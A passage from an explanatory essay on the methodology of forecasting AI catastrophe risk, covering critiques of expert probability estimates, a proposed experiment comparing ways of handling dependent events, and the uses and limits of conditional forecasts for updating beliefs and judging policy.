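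Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because the logarithmic rule has an infinite penalty for giving 0 percent to something that happens. A forecaster who thinks 0.1 and 10 percent are equally plausible gets the best expected score by answering 5.05 percent. But that is the right answer for someone with those beliefs, so this effect doesn't inflate the estimate. Their concern about selection is stronger. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to study it or to take up forecasting, and forecasts of AI catastrophe, unlike election forecasts, can't be checked against regular results that would expose a shared bias.

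The main practical reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk, because even a government that does nothing about AI is acting on a view of it. A written estimate at least lets others see and criticize that view. This is a good reason to write down assumptions, but it isn't a reason to trust the final number.

A model can also be useful when its overall risk estimate is unreliable. Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers help analysts compare scenarios and find the steps where a safeguard would do the most good, though they caution against giving numbers too much weight just because they look precise. The MTAIR researchers cite a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Using a shared model moved the discussion to specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organizations involved eventually supported the same plan. AI may be harder, because that dispute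 was about costs and effects that people could study. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using AI risk probabilities in public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and researchers.

### A test that could separate the methods

A forecasting method that accounts for dependence should better predict which events happen together. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning forecasters to judge combinations of events directly, estimate a chain of conditional probabilities, fill in a cross-impact table, or give only marginal probabilities for someone else to multiply. All the forecasters would predict the same events over the next year or two, such as new capabilities, laws, accidents and pauses in training.

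The researchers would have to score combinations of events, because scores for single events don't show whether a forecaster understands how the events are connected. In the earlier example with 100 futures, a forecaster who assumes independence can get the probability of each event right and still put the chance of both at 12.5 percent instead of 20.

With a logarithmic score for the four possible outcomes, a forecaster who knew the true table would need about 75 pairs like this one to have a 95 percent chance of beating the forecaster who assumes independence. Collecting that many is realistic, but the pairs would have to be unrelated, and events in AI share many causes. One unexpected breakthrough in 2027 could decide dozens of questions at once, so the test should cover several years and include other fields.

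The result would show which method works best for ordinary events over short periods. It would also show whether a cross-impact table, which takes more work, improves on a short conditional chain. This would be worth knowing even if neither could give a reliable probability of catastrophe.

### What conditional forecasts can show

The Forecasting Research Institute also works on conditional questions, which can connect near-term events to long-term risks. A forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 10 percent and the chance of a major AI accident by 2028 at 20 percent. If the accident would raise the forecaster's estimate to 18 percent, its absence has to lower it to 8 percent, because 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. It would be inconsistent to say that the accident would raise the estimate but that its absence would leave the estimate unchanged.

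Researchers can ask the forecaster again in 2028. If the accident has happened and the forecaster now says 30 percent instead of 18, the earlier answer probably understated how much the accident would matter, unless other news explains the change. This would test whether people forecasting AI risk update as much when they suppose an event as when they see it, but it would not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

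Near-term events can also help someone decide whom to trust. Suppose a worried group puts the risk at 20 percent and a skeptical group puts it at 1 percent. A reader who trusts them equally would put it at 10.5 percent. The worried group thinks a certain event has a 60 percent chance of happening by 2028, and the skeptics think it has a 20 percent chance. If it happens, the reader should give the worried group 75 percent of the weight, which raises the estimate to about 15 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 7 percent.

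This works only if the groups disagree about the near future, because an event that both groups expect can't show which of them is right. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and the experts agreed on many predictions about AI's development but disagreed about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

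Another weakness of conditional questions is that they can be scored only if the condition comes true. If the condition has a 10 percent chance, nine out of ten such questions will, on average, never be scored. The conditions that matter most for AI risk, such as a trillion dollars of damage, are also ones everybody hopes will never be met.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether a policy works. Suppose strict regulation always halves the risk of catastrophe. Danger is obvious in 30 percent of futures. In those futures, the risk is 20 percent without strict regulation and 10 percent with it. In the other 70 percent, the risk is 2 percent without it and 1 percent with it. Governments regulate strictly in 80 percent of the futures with obvious danger and 10 percent of the others. The risk is then 8 percent in futures with strict regulation and 3.6 percent in those without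 it, because governments regulate mostly when the situation is already dangerous.

Both numbers are correct conditional probabilities, and a chain of steps would need them. But a government that used them to measure the effect of regulation would conclude that regulation more than doubles the risk. An analyst who adds a policy to a cross-impact table has to ask experts what would happen if someone imposed the policy whatever the circumstances, not what they would expect if they learned that it had been adopted.

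Forecasters disagree least about the steps that researchers can test soonest. Carlsmith and the superforecaster panel, for example, differed far less about whether people would build dangerous systems than about whether those systems would cause a catastrophe.
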